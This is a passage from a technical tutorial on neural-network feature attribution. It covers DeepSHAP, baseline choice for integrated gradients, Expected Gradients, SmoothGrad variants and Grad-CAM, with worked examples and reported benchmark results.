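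The two methods gave different results on an LSTM, whose gates multiply activations together. For example, ReLU(x_1 − 1) × ReLU(x_2) is 2 × 2 = 4 at (3, 2) and 0 at a baseline of (0, 0), so the attributions should sum to 4. If software changes only the slopes of the ReLUs and keeps the ordinary gradient for the product, x_1 and x_2 get 4 each, which sums to 8. Ancona and colleagues conclude that users should avoid this form of DeepLIFT for such networks. The error comes from the missing rule for products, and the rule in the 2016 preprint would give each input 2.

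### DeepSHAP and many baselines

DeepLIFT scores depend on a single baseline, though several are often equally reasonable. Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which passes Shapley values for small parts of a network back through DeepLIFT's chain rule. This gives max-pooling a proper rule, because the Shapley values of a maximum are easy to compute. Lundberg and Lee used the average input as the baseline, which is correct only if the network is linear and the features are independent.

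Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, corrected this. The user should compute the attributions a(x, x') for each baseline x' in a set D and average the results:

a(x) = (1/|D|) Σ_{x' in D} a(x, x')

For the function |x|, suppose the baselines are −1 and 1 and the input is 1. Measured from the average baseline, 0, x gets an attribution of 1. Measured from either actual baseline, it gets 0 because the output is 1 at both, so the average attribution is also 0. An attribution of 0 is right for comparing the prediction with typical ones. The proof for Shapley values is short because each one is an average of differences in output, and averaging over baselines first or feature orders first gives the same result.

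Chen and colleagues compared a black baseline with 1,000 random training images as baselines on CIFAR-10. The black baseline gave dark regions almost no attribution, even where they seemed to matter, and averaging over the 1,000 baselines restored attribution to those regions. The number of backward passes grows with the number of baselines, so 1,000 baselines take about 1,000 times as much computation as one.

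Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary baseline but not the error of the chain rule. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore classes DeepSHAP as biased. It reports that DeepSHAP's and DeepLIFT's estimates are both systematically off, and that DASP, a slower method, comes closer to the true Shapley values than DeepLIFT does. Methods that sample feature orders at random are noisy but approach the exact value with more samples, whereas DeepSHAP gives the same approximate answer every time. In the 2019 paper, on a single ReLU with four inputs, RevealCancel came much closer to the exact values than Rescale, and a refinement of RevealCancel came slightly closer still.

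DeepSHAP can also explain a series of different kinds of models in which one model's output is an input to the next. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes a bank that feeds a credit score from another company into its own loan model. The bank attributes its decision to the credit score and its other inputs, and the other company uses a generalised Rescale rule to distribute the score's share among its own features. Neither has to show the other its model. The paper reports that DeepSHAP ran about ten times faster than methods that treat the model as a black box, with explanations of similar quality.

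## Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline among the input features. Changing the baseline therefore changes what the attributions explain, and often produces very different attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant could compare her with the average applicant or with the applicants it accepted. The two comparisons may attribute the rejection to different features, and both can be correct.

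Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the whole score of the input and readers can ignore the baseline. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal, which a low score does not guarantee. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can make its score for "elephant" zero, but attributions measured from that picture could reflect the tampering as well as the elephant in the input. For object recognition, they suggest a black image or random noise, and note that black may show edges more cleanly.

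### Four baselines with a score of zero

Many baselines can satisfy this advice. Suppose x_1 is the price of a product, x_2 is the number sold, and F = x_1·x_2 is the revenue. At the input (1, 1), the revenue is 1. The four baselines below all have zero revenue, but integrated gradients gives different attributions for each.

| Baseline | Comparison | Attribution of price | Attribution of sales |
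|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | No price and no sales | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | The same price, no sales | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | The same number, given away | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | Twice the price, no sales | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the path runs from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The slope for the price is x_2, which averages 0.5 along the path, and the price falls by 1, so its attribution is −0.5. The slope for sales is x_1, which averages 1.5, and sales rise by 1, so their attribution is 1.5. More generally, a baseline of (a, 0) gives attributions of (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2, so choosing a suitable a can produce any split that adds up to 1.

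A price of zero is also information, so (0, 0) is not free of signal, even though it seems to be. The function alone can't determine which row to prefer, so the choice has to depend on what the user wants to know.

### Features that match the baseline

In the second row, the price gets an attribution of zero, although there would be no revenue without it. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average slope by x_i − x'_i, so a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero, however much the network relies on it. DeepLIFT also gives such a feature zero.

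Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that integrated gradients gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline value. They used Inception V4, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the heatmap for "killer whale" did not highlight the black parts of the whale. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for parts of that colour. They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk.

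A zero attribution makes sense if the baseline value really stands for missing information. Black pixels and a blood sugar of 0 don't.

### Baselines for images and measurements

An all-zero baseline is simple and suits handwritten digits, where black is the background. In other data, zero may be an unusual value. Lelièvre and Chen point out that the activity of a resting brain is rarely flat at zero. The meaning of zero also depends on how the software prepares the data. If it subtracts the average colour from every photograph, an all-zero input represents that average colour, not black. Adding a constant to every input also changes what zero represents, and later tests with shifted inputs use this effect.

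The mean of the training data gives each feature a typical value, but those values may never occur together. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this objection and suggests alternatives for weather models, such as the average for that day of the year or a reference forecast. It also tries the mean as a baseline for the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose state circles two lobes. All three variables seem unimportant near the centre, as one would expect, because the state there is close to the baseline.

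The mean can also have the wrong score. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common in the revenue example, both have a revenue of 0, but their mean of (0.5, 0.5) has a revenue of 0.25. With that mean as the baseline, the attributions are 0.375 each, so they add up to 0.75 instead of the total revenue of 1.

A blurred copy of the photograph lacks detail, which people readily recognise as missing information. However, blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so Sturmfels and colleagues warn that this baseline favours fine detail. If a network recognises a beach by its broad bands of blue and yellow, the blurred copy still contains those bands.

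Sturmfels and colleagues also try using the image farthest from the input as the baseline, to avoid the blind spot completely. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.2 becomes 1 and a pixel of 0.8 becomes 0, so every pixel differs from its baseline by at least half the range. But the result is a high-contrast negative that still contains much of the photograph's content, so it represents missing information poorly.

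The choice of baseline can matter as much as the path. Kim and colleagues compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, again scoring each attribution by adding and removing pixels in order. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

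Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that Spectral IG is robust to the choice of baseline, but its lead over integrated gradients shrinks from 0.189 with the zero image to 0.010 with the blurred copy. On this test, changing the baseline gives integrated gradients most of the improvement that the new path provides.

A random-noise baseline contains no object and, unlike a single-colour baseline, doesn't deny attribution to every pixel of one colour. But some of its pixels will nearly match the photograph by chance and get almost no attribution, which leaves specks in the heatmap. Averaging the attributions over many noise baselines removes the specks. If the noise is centred on the photograph itself, the average closely resembles one version of SmoothGrad.

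### Expected Gradients

Baselines can also come from real data. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, propose Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines from the training set:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x'_i) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i]

Here E is the average over random training examples x' and random values of α between 0 and 1. The computation needs no separate integral for each baseline:

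1. Pick a random training example x' and a random α.
2. Compute the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from x' to x.
3. Multiply it, feature by feature, by x − x'.
4. Repeat with new random choices and average the results.

With Expected Gradients, the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the training examples. The method compares a black pixel with the colours at the same position in other photographs, so the pixel can receive credit. However, the attributions converge more slowly. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 gradients for each method and found that completeness was harder to reach with Expected Gradients than with a single baseline.

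As with DeepSHAP, averaging the attributions from several baselines is different from computing attributions from the average baseline. In the revenue example, the attributions from (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to 0.5 for each input and account for the whole revenue, while those from the mean baseline do not account for all of it.

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with integrated gradients on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of how well a method finds the important features. Expected Gradients did better on 17 of them, but the margins were small. On one typical measure, it scored 3.73, compared with 3.67 for integrated gradients and 0.10 for the plain gradient. Their significance test overstates the evidence because it treats the 18 measures as independent trials, although they are closely related.

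*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that Expected Gradients often gives irrelevant background too much attribution. This is probably because background pixels nearly always differ from those in other photographs, so even a small gradient gives them some attribution.

Another problem is that a baseline from the same class as the input shares the evidence the user wants to see. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of pathology slides, therefore takes the baselines for a tumour slide from tumour-free slides. Particle physicists have similarly averaged over background events, which *FRInGe* (2026) reports can give more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros. Tumour-free baselines suit the question of why a slide shows a tumour rather than healthy tissue, but they do not explain how it differs from tumour slides in general.

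### DNA and text

Shrikumar and colleagues tried two baselines for DNA, background letter frequencies and shuffled sequences, and both have drawbacks. The frequencies give every position a mixture of four letters, which no real sequence contains. A shuffled copy consists of real letters but usually breaks up patterns such as GATA. Some positions will have the same letter after shuffling and get zero attribution, so averaging over several shuffles is necessary.

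A less obvious drawback of shuffled baselines is that they hide any effect of the sequence's overall composition and show only the effect of letter order. If a network's output depends only on the proportion of G and C, every shuffled copy gives the same output as the original, and the attributions add up to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text, although these correspond to no word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents complete unimportance. In the baseline for their translation network, they kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence, so only the words between them differed from the input.

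Siwek and colleagues used padding tokens as the baseline for news articles. These are valid inputs, but they normally fill the space after a text, so a text made only of padding is unusual. For models trained to fill in masked words, a mask token comes closer to representing a missing word. However, those models were trained mostly on sentences with a few masks, so a fully masked sentence is also unusual. Many models that generate text from left to right have no mask token.

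### Experiments that compare baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on Inception V4. They took 1,000 correctly classified photographs and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred version. They judged a ranking better if the logit fell faster. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that such tests favour baselines that resemble the way they delete information.

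Sturmfels and colleagues also removed a whole box around the heatmap's centre of mass, because neighbouring pixels can reveal the value of a deleted one. All the baselines then scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. A random map's centre of mass is near the middle of the photograph, where the object usually is, so even a random map puts the box in roughly the right place. They do not name a best baseline, and their results don't support choosing one.

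Judging attributions by eye is no safer. Another experiment used handwritten digits with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness revealed the correct label. The network reached over 99 per cent accuracy, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected Gradients highlighted the patch. A simple edge detector traced the digit, which looks more convincing to a person but doesn't reflect the network's heavy reliance on the patch.

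### Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients

In April 2026, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, proposed averaging over baselines without using other data. Their baselines all lie on the straight line from a starting baseline x' to the input x. Integrated gradients from a point on that line adds up the slopes from there onwards, so the slope at a fraction α of the line counts only for baselines that come before it. The average is therefore

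PS_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫_0^1 G(α) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

where G(α) is the share of baselines before α. If the baselines are spread evenly, G(α) = α, so slopes near x' count for almost nothing and slopes near x count almost fully. Software can compute this weighted integral directly, at the same cost as ordinary integrated gradients.

Kamalov and colleagues proved that, if random noise affects the slopes independently at each point, even spacing reduces the variance of the attributions to a third. They confirmed this in 1,000 trials on each of three functions with three variables, but did not test it on a trained network.

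The result overstates the improvement, because the method also shrinks the attributions. For a linear function, it halves every attribution but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58 per cent of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15 per cent relative to the attributions.

Ordinary completeness also fails, because the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output along the line instead of F(x) − F(x'). In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x' = 0 and x = 2, the input gets 0.25 instead of 1 because the output rises only in the first half of the line, where the gradients get small weights. This brings back part of the saturation problem that integrated gradients was meant to solve.

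The method's attributions still depend on the starting baseline. In the revenue example, starting at (0, 0) gives 1/3 to each feature, while starting at (2, 0) gives −1/3 to the price and 2/3 to sales. A feature that equals its value in x' still gets zero because it doesn't change along the line.

### Real examples or neutral inputs

Researchers disagree about whether a baseline should be an input that could occur in practice. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, objects that the path from a black or mean baseline to the input may cross regions not covered by the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues want the attributions to reflect only the input, but a real photograph used as the baseline brings in its own features.

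Using a real example as the baseline also solves only part of the problem. The baseline then resembles the training data, but the points on the path from it to the input may not. The midpoint between two photographs, for example, looks like a double exposure, which is no more like the training data than a darkened photograph is.

A related dispute over Shapley values concerns how to replace a missing feature. Some researchers use values that are consistent with the known features. Suppose a model outputs x_1, and x_2 is always a copy of x_1. Knowing x_2 then reveals the output, so this approach gives x_2 half the credit even though the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, show that the approach is also highly sensitive to sparse data and can give counterintuitive attributions. Expected Gradients also takes its baselines from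 real data, but it gives x_2 no credit because the model's gradient with respect to x_2 is zero everywhere.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right approach depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which features the model uses, while a biologist looking for genes related to a disease may also want to find those the model does not use because they duplicate others.

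Hentschel's middle way for integrated gradients starts from the question of why the model did not make a neutral prediction. For regression, the neutral prediction is the average outcome. If houses sell for 200,000 dollars on average, his baselines are real houses that the model prices near that amount, with more weight on closer ones. Expected Gradients would use all the houses, including mansions and cottages. If the average predicted price is also near 200,000 dollars, both methods have about the same total to explain, but they can divide it differently among the features.

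Hentschel calls Expected Gradients biased for this reason, though it is biased only as an answer to his question. Neutrality alone doesn't determine how the credit is divided either, because all four baselines in the revenue example have the same score. The division would depend on how often each baseline occurs in the data. If 90 per cent of the neutral examples were (1, 0) and the rest (0, 1), price would get 0.1 and sales 0.9. This is reasonable if the data reflect the comparison the user has in mind, but misleading if they only reflect how someone collected them.

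### From the question to the report

No baseline is right for every purpose, but users can make the choice open to inspection:

1. Write down the comparison in words before computing anything, for example "Why is this patient's predicted risk higher than that of healthy patients of the same age?"
2. Choose at least two baselines, or sets of baselines, that fit this sentence. Run the model on them and check that the outputs make sense.
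3. Look for important features whose values match the baseline, since they will get zero.
4. Compute the attributions for each baseline. When averaging over many, double the number and check that the results stay the same.
5. Report the baselines, their scores and any feature whose sign or rank changes between them, even if the software filled in zeros by default.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) takes this approach with a network that detects depression from brain recordings. The paper explains 4,000 correctly detected samples with both a baseline of zeros, which represents no signal, and a baseline of random noise with the same mean and variance as the training recordings.

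When two baselines give different attributions, the interpretation depends on whether the baselines represent the same comparison. If they do, as with two sets of shuffled DNA, the difference reflects uncertainty and should be reported with the result. Attributions from baselines that represent different comparisons should be reported separately, because averaging them would obscure both results. In the revenue example, a report should state that the price contributed −0.5 compared with charging twice as much and selling nothing, and 1 compared with giving the product away, rather than average the price's attributions over the four baselines.

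## Averaging over noise with SmoothGrad

Even with a suitable score, method and baseline, a heatmap of a photograph often looks speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. In maps of the plain gradient, the likely cause is that each ReLU's slope jumps at its threshold. Each combination of active and inactive ReLUs makes the network a different linear function, so a slight change in the photograph can switch a ReLU on or off and make the gradient jump, even though the output does not.

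Suppose a network with one input, x, outputs x plus a zigzag that rises and falls between −0.01 and 0.01, with slopes of 10 and −10. The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope is always 11 or −9.

Smilkov and colleagues observed such jumps in the image classifier Inception V3. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably. They acknowledge that the speckle could still be meaningful, since a network could really base its decision on scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean its own maps, still treats the question as open.

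### The procedure and its settings

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at the input with an average of gradients around it:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_{k=1}^{n} ∇F(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel. The computation has four steps:

1. Choose σ as a fraction of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values.
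2. Make n copies of the image and add fresh noise to each.
3. Compute the gradient of the same score for every copy.
4. Average the n gradients, pixel by pixel.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the input range, or about 25 to 50 for pixel values from 0 to 255. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. The same averaging works with other methods, and they also applied it to integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Averaging integrated gradients over 50 copies, with 50 integration steps each, requires 2,500 gradients.

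If σ is too small, the copies have nearly the same gradient and the speckle remains. In the zigzag example, a σ of 0.0001 usually leaves the slope at 11 or −9, while a σ of 0.01 brings the average to 1. If σ is too large, the noise hides the object, and the map shows how the network responds to noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that the best noise level varies from image to image.

Averaging too few copies leaves a random error. Each slope in the zigzag example is 10 away from the average, so the mean of 50 copies is typically off by 10/√50, or about 1.4, which is more than the true average of 1. With 800 copies, the typical error is 0.35.

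### The gradient of a blurred function

Averaging the network's output over the noise gives a new function:

F_σ(x) = E[F(x + ε)]

With enough copies, SmoothGrad is the gradient of F_σ. A small step in x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average output equals the average of the slopes. (F_σ is different from the network's output for a blurred photograph, because the averaging runs over whole images and not over neighbouring pixels.)

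The saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a plain gradient of 0 at x = 2. With σ = 1, a noisy copy of the input has a 0.16 probability of falling below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is 0.16. With σ = 0.5, it is only 0.02. SmoothGrad thus partly relieves saturation, by an amount that depends on the user's noise setting. The same noise also distorts slopes that were right. At x = 0.5 the slope is 1, but averaging with σ = 1 lowers it to 0.69.

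SmoothGrad may not help when the evidence is spread over many pixels. Suppose the network applies the same function to the mean of 100 pixels, all equal to 2. If the noise in each pixel has σ = 1, it mostly cancels in the mean, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The threshold at 1 is then ten standard deviations away, so the average gradient is practically 0.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. For one input, their expansion begins

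SG(x) ≈ F'(x) + (σ²/2) F'''(x) + (σ⁴/8) F'''''(x) + …

They mistakenly conclude that the expansion has no smoothing term, only higher derivatives, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) repeats their conclusion. The higher derivatives do the smoothing. Where the slope F' has a peak, F''' is negative and lowers it, and where F' has a trough, F''' is positive and raises it. The expansion also requires a smooth function. In a ReLU network, the higher derivatives are 0 wherever they exist, so the formula would give 0 for the saturated network at x = 2 instead of 0.16.

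Blurring makes it less clear which function the map explains. A plain gradient describes the trained network at one input, while SmoothGrad describes F_σ, which changes with σ. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) report that noise of 10 to 20 per cent can push images across the decision boundary and lower accuracy significantly. A SmoothGrad map for "dog" can therefore include gradients from images that the network no longer classifies as dogs. Bykov and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad works because the noise pushes images across the boundary, near which the gradient is strongest.

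Averaged gradients, like plain gradients, also lack completeness because they do not add up to a change in the output. Integrated gradients averaged over noisy inputs add up to the average output for those inputs minus the output at the baseline. For the saturated network, with σ = 1 and a baseline of 0, this averaging lowers the attribution from 1 to 0.92. Smoothing also keeps any sensitivity the underlying method has to shifts in the input.

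### Squares, variances and noisy weights

Averaging can cancel real effects as well as speckle. At x = 0, the function |x| rises on both sides, so the slopes of −1 and 1 average to 0, although the input matters. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, point out that averaging over symmetric noise always loses this kind of effect.

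Two variants avoid the cancellation. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient, feature by feature, before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. The table gives all three for σ = 1 and many noisy copies.

| Function | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
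| 3x, anywhere | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| \|x\| at x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| x plus the zigzag, anywhere | 1 | 101 | 100 |

Neither variant keeps the sign of the gradient, and doubling the model's output multiplies both variants' attributions by four. In a linear model with one feature, VarGrad gives that feature an attribution of zero, which violates sensitivity. Seo and colleagues explain this by showing that VarGrad's expansion contains only higher derivatives and no gradient term.

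In the last row, squaring brings back the roughness that SmoothGrad removes. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the gradient as a filter that amplifies fine ripples in the function, and noise as one that suppresses them. This description fits SmoothGrad well. They also apply it to the squared version, but the zigzag is a counterexample, because its average squared slope stays near 101 however large σ becomes.

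Despite these oddities, the squared and variance versions did much better than SmoothGrad in later retraining tests. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the original SmoothGrad paper never described the squared version, although its released code squared by default. A map labelled "SmoothGrad" may therefore show squared values.

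NoiseGrad, introduced by Bykov and colleagues, adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the attribution, and averages the attributions from many such altered networks. Bykov and colleagues suggest using enough noise to remove about 5 per cent of the network's accuracy above random guessing. For a ten-class network, accuracy would fall from 90 to 86 per cent. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image, at half the usual level for each.

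Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018), in *BayesGrad*, had already averaged over networks by randomly switching off units. Their inputs are numbers that represent the atoms in a molecule, and they object that after noise is added, these numbers no longer correspond to any real atom. The same objection applies to word embeddings. Noisy weights avoid this problem, but the result describes a collection of altered networks. It can also violate implementation invariance, since two networks that compute the same function may react differently to noise in their weights.

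### SmoothGrad as a fitted line

LIME, a popular method that needs no gradients, alters an input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them. The coefficients of that model are the explanation. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that SmoothGrad agrees with a version they call C-LIME, which adds normally distributed noise to continuous features and fits a linear model by least squares. As the number of copies grows, both methods approach

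SG_i(x) = cov(a_i, F(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of x and cov is the covariance. The right-hand side is the usual formula for the slope of a fitted line. For one feature, the equality follows from a property of the normal density p:

p'(a) = −(a − x) p(a) / σ²

The covariance is the integral of (a − x) F(a) p(a), which therefore equals −σ² times the integral of F(a) p'(a). Integration by parts turns this into σ² times the average slope of F.

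The result means that SmoothGrad is the slope of the straight line that best fits the network's outputs around the input. For the saturated network at x = 2, with σ = 1, this line has a slope of 0.16, because the output is the same for most of the noisy copies and lower for the rest. The proof does not cover ordinary LIME, which usually weights the altered inputs by their closeness to the original and, for photographs, hides whole patches of the image.

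The two methods can also require very different amounts of computation. On tables with 11 and 15 features, Agarwal and colleagues found that the methods agreed after about 100 copies. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and fitting that many coefficients by least squares requires at least as many copies, whereas SmoothGrad gets a slope for every input from each backward pass.

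Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad is stable if the length of the network's gradient never exceeds some bound G. Moving the input by a distance r then changes the average gradient by at most a fixed multiple of G × r/σ. They give the multiple as 1/2, which is too small. For |x| with σ = 1, moving from 0 to 0.1 changes SmoothGrad by 0.08, so the multiple must be about 0.8. More noise therefore guarantees more stability, but partly by making the maps of different inputs more alike.

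### Cleaner maps and more accurate ones

The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, with the highlights on the object rather than the background. The improvement was greatest for objects on uniform backgrounds. When an image contained two objects, the maps for the two classes also looked easier to tell apart.

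Judging the maps by eye gives weak evidence about the network, because averaging would smooth the picture even if the scattered pixels really did drive the decision. In the same comparison, Guided Backpropagation produced the sharpest maps, although it is insensitive to the network's weights. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothGrad may work for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

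Bykov and colleagues later measured the improvement on handwritten digits placed over random photographs. The backgrounds were unrelated to the digits, so a good map should highlight the digit itself. They also measured faithfulness, the correlation between the attributions of removed pixels and the resulting change in output. The table's last column gives the largest change in the map after a small change to the image, so lower is better.

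| Method | Highlights on the digit | Faithfulness | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

SmoothGrad placed its highlights noticeably better than the plain gradient but was hardly any better at predicting the effect of removing pixels. Akita and colleagues also found a small gain in a test with a known answer. They trained 30 networks to detect pyridine, a ring-shaped group of atoms, and checked whether the attributions highlighted the atoms in the ring. The average score was 0.506 for the plain gradient, 0.514 for SmoothGrad and 0.544 for BayesGrad, and the first two scores varied by about 0.04 between networks.

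Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested SmoothGrad on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and found that the values at individual pixels kept changing as the number of noisy copies rose from 50 to 800, even where the maps looked the same. The maps were also highly sensitive to the noise level.

Their more worrying result concerns two versions of the network ResNet-50, one trained normally (76 per cent accuracy) and one trained to resist small malicious changes to its input (56 per cent). As the number of noisy copies increased, the similarity between the normal network's SmoothGrad map and the other network's plain gradient map rose to as much as about 1.4 times its original level. This may partly be because both maps are smooth and show the same object. But if smoothing makes the maps of different networks look alike, a smooth map is weaker evidence about the network that produced it.

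The noise level can reverse the ranking of two features. For the function 0.1·x_1 + 1 − ReLU(1 − x_2) at x_2 = 2, SmoothGrad always gives x_1 a value of 0.1, but it gives x_2 a value of 0.02 with σ = 0.5 and 0.16 with σ = 1, so raising σ moves x_2 above x_1. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the squared version can give contradictory results in a similar way, and propose either choosing σ by a fixed rule or combining maps from several noise levels. A simpler precaution is to compute the map at 5, 10 and 20 per cent noise, with enough copies that a new random seed gives the same values, and to report any feature whose sign or rank changes.

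## Mapping image regions with class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad reduces the specks in a pixel-level map by averaging. Class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM avoid these specks by attributing the score to positions in a late convolutional layer, each of which corresponds to a region of the image. They produce a coarse heatmap, usually a smooth blob over part of the image.

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. Each filter produces one feature map, with large values where the filter's pattern occurs. Pooling layers shrink the maps. VGG-16, a standard image network, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. These late maps respond to patterns such as parts of objects and still record roughly where the patterns are. The positions become hard to trace once VGG-16 feeds all the cells into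 fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every cell.

### Swapping the sums

Some networks use global average pooling instead, which replaces each feature map by its average, and then compute the logits in a single layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that this ending makes it easy to trace a logit back to places in the image. Let A^k_ij be the activation of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in a map, and w_k the weight of map k for the chosen class. The logit is

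S = Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_ij Σ_k w_k A^k_ij

Both versions add up the same products. The first goes through the feature maps one at a time, and the second goes through the cells. The inner sum of the second version is the class activation map:

CAM_ij = Σ_k w_k A^k_ij

For example, suppose a network has two 2 by 2 feature maps. The first is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, the second is 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and their weights for "dog" are 2 and −1. Both maps average 1, so the logit is 2 − 1 = 1. The CAM is 8 at the top left, −4 at the bottom right and 0 in the other two cells, which also averages 1. Apart from the constant Z, a CAM therefore satisfies completeness, with feature maps of zeros as the baseline. (This requires a last layer without a bias, and Zhou and colleagues set theirs to 0.)

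In one photograph, the CAM map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of a building, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. But using CAM on existing networks required replacing their fully connected layers and retraining. This raised VGG's classification error from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent and the older AlexNet's from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent. Adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9 per cent.

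Zhou and colleagues also removed some of GoogLeNet's late layers to get a finer grid, of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The network then made more classification errors, but its localisation error fell from 60.1 to 56.4 per cent. When they pooled by the maximum instead of the average, the localisation error was 57.8 per cent. They explain that the average rises with every part of an object the network finds, while the maximum depends only on the most distinctive part.

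### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended CAM to networks without global average pooling by using gradients in place of the weights w_k:

1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's logit y with respect to every activation in those maps.
3. Average the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij.
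4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results cell by cell.
5. Set negative values to zero, so that the map is ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).
6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.

This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and no retraining.

In a network with global average pooling, the logit includes every activation in map k multiplied by w_k/Z, so the gradient is w_k/Z in every cell and its average α_k is also w_k/Z. Before step 5, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM divided by Z, and dividing by this constant makes no difference once software rescales the colours. (The main text of the Grad-CAM paper gives α_k = w_k, but its appendix includes the factor 1/Z.) In the example, Grad-CAM gives 2 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right, which add up to the logit of 1.

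Step 5 removes the −1. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture, and keeping them raised the localisation error from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent. But the remaining 2 no longer equals the logit, and the map doesn't show that the bottom right counted against "dog". To show such regions, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and repeat the procedure.

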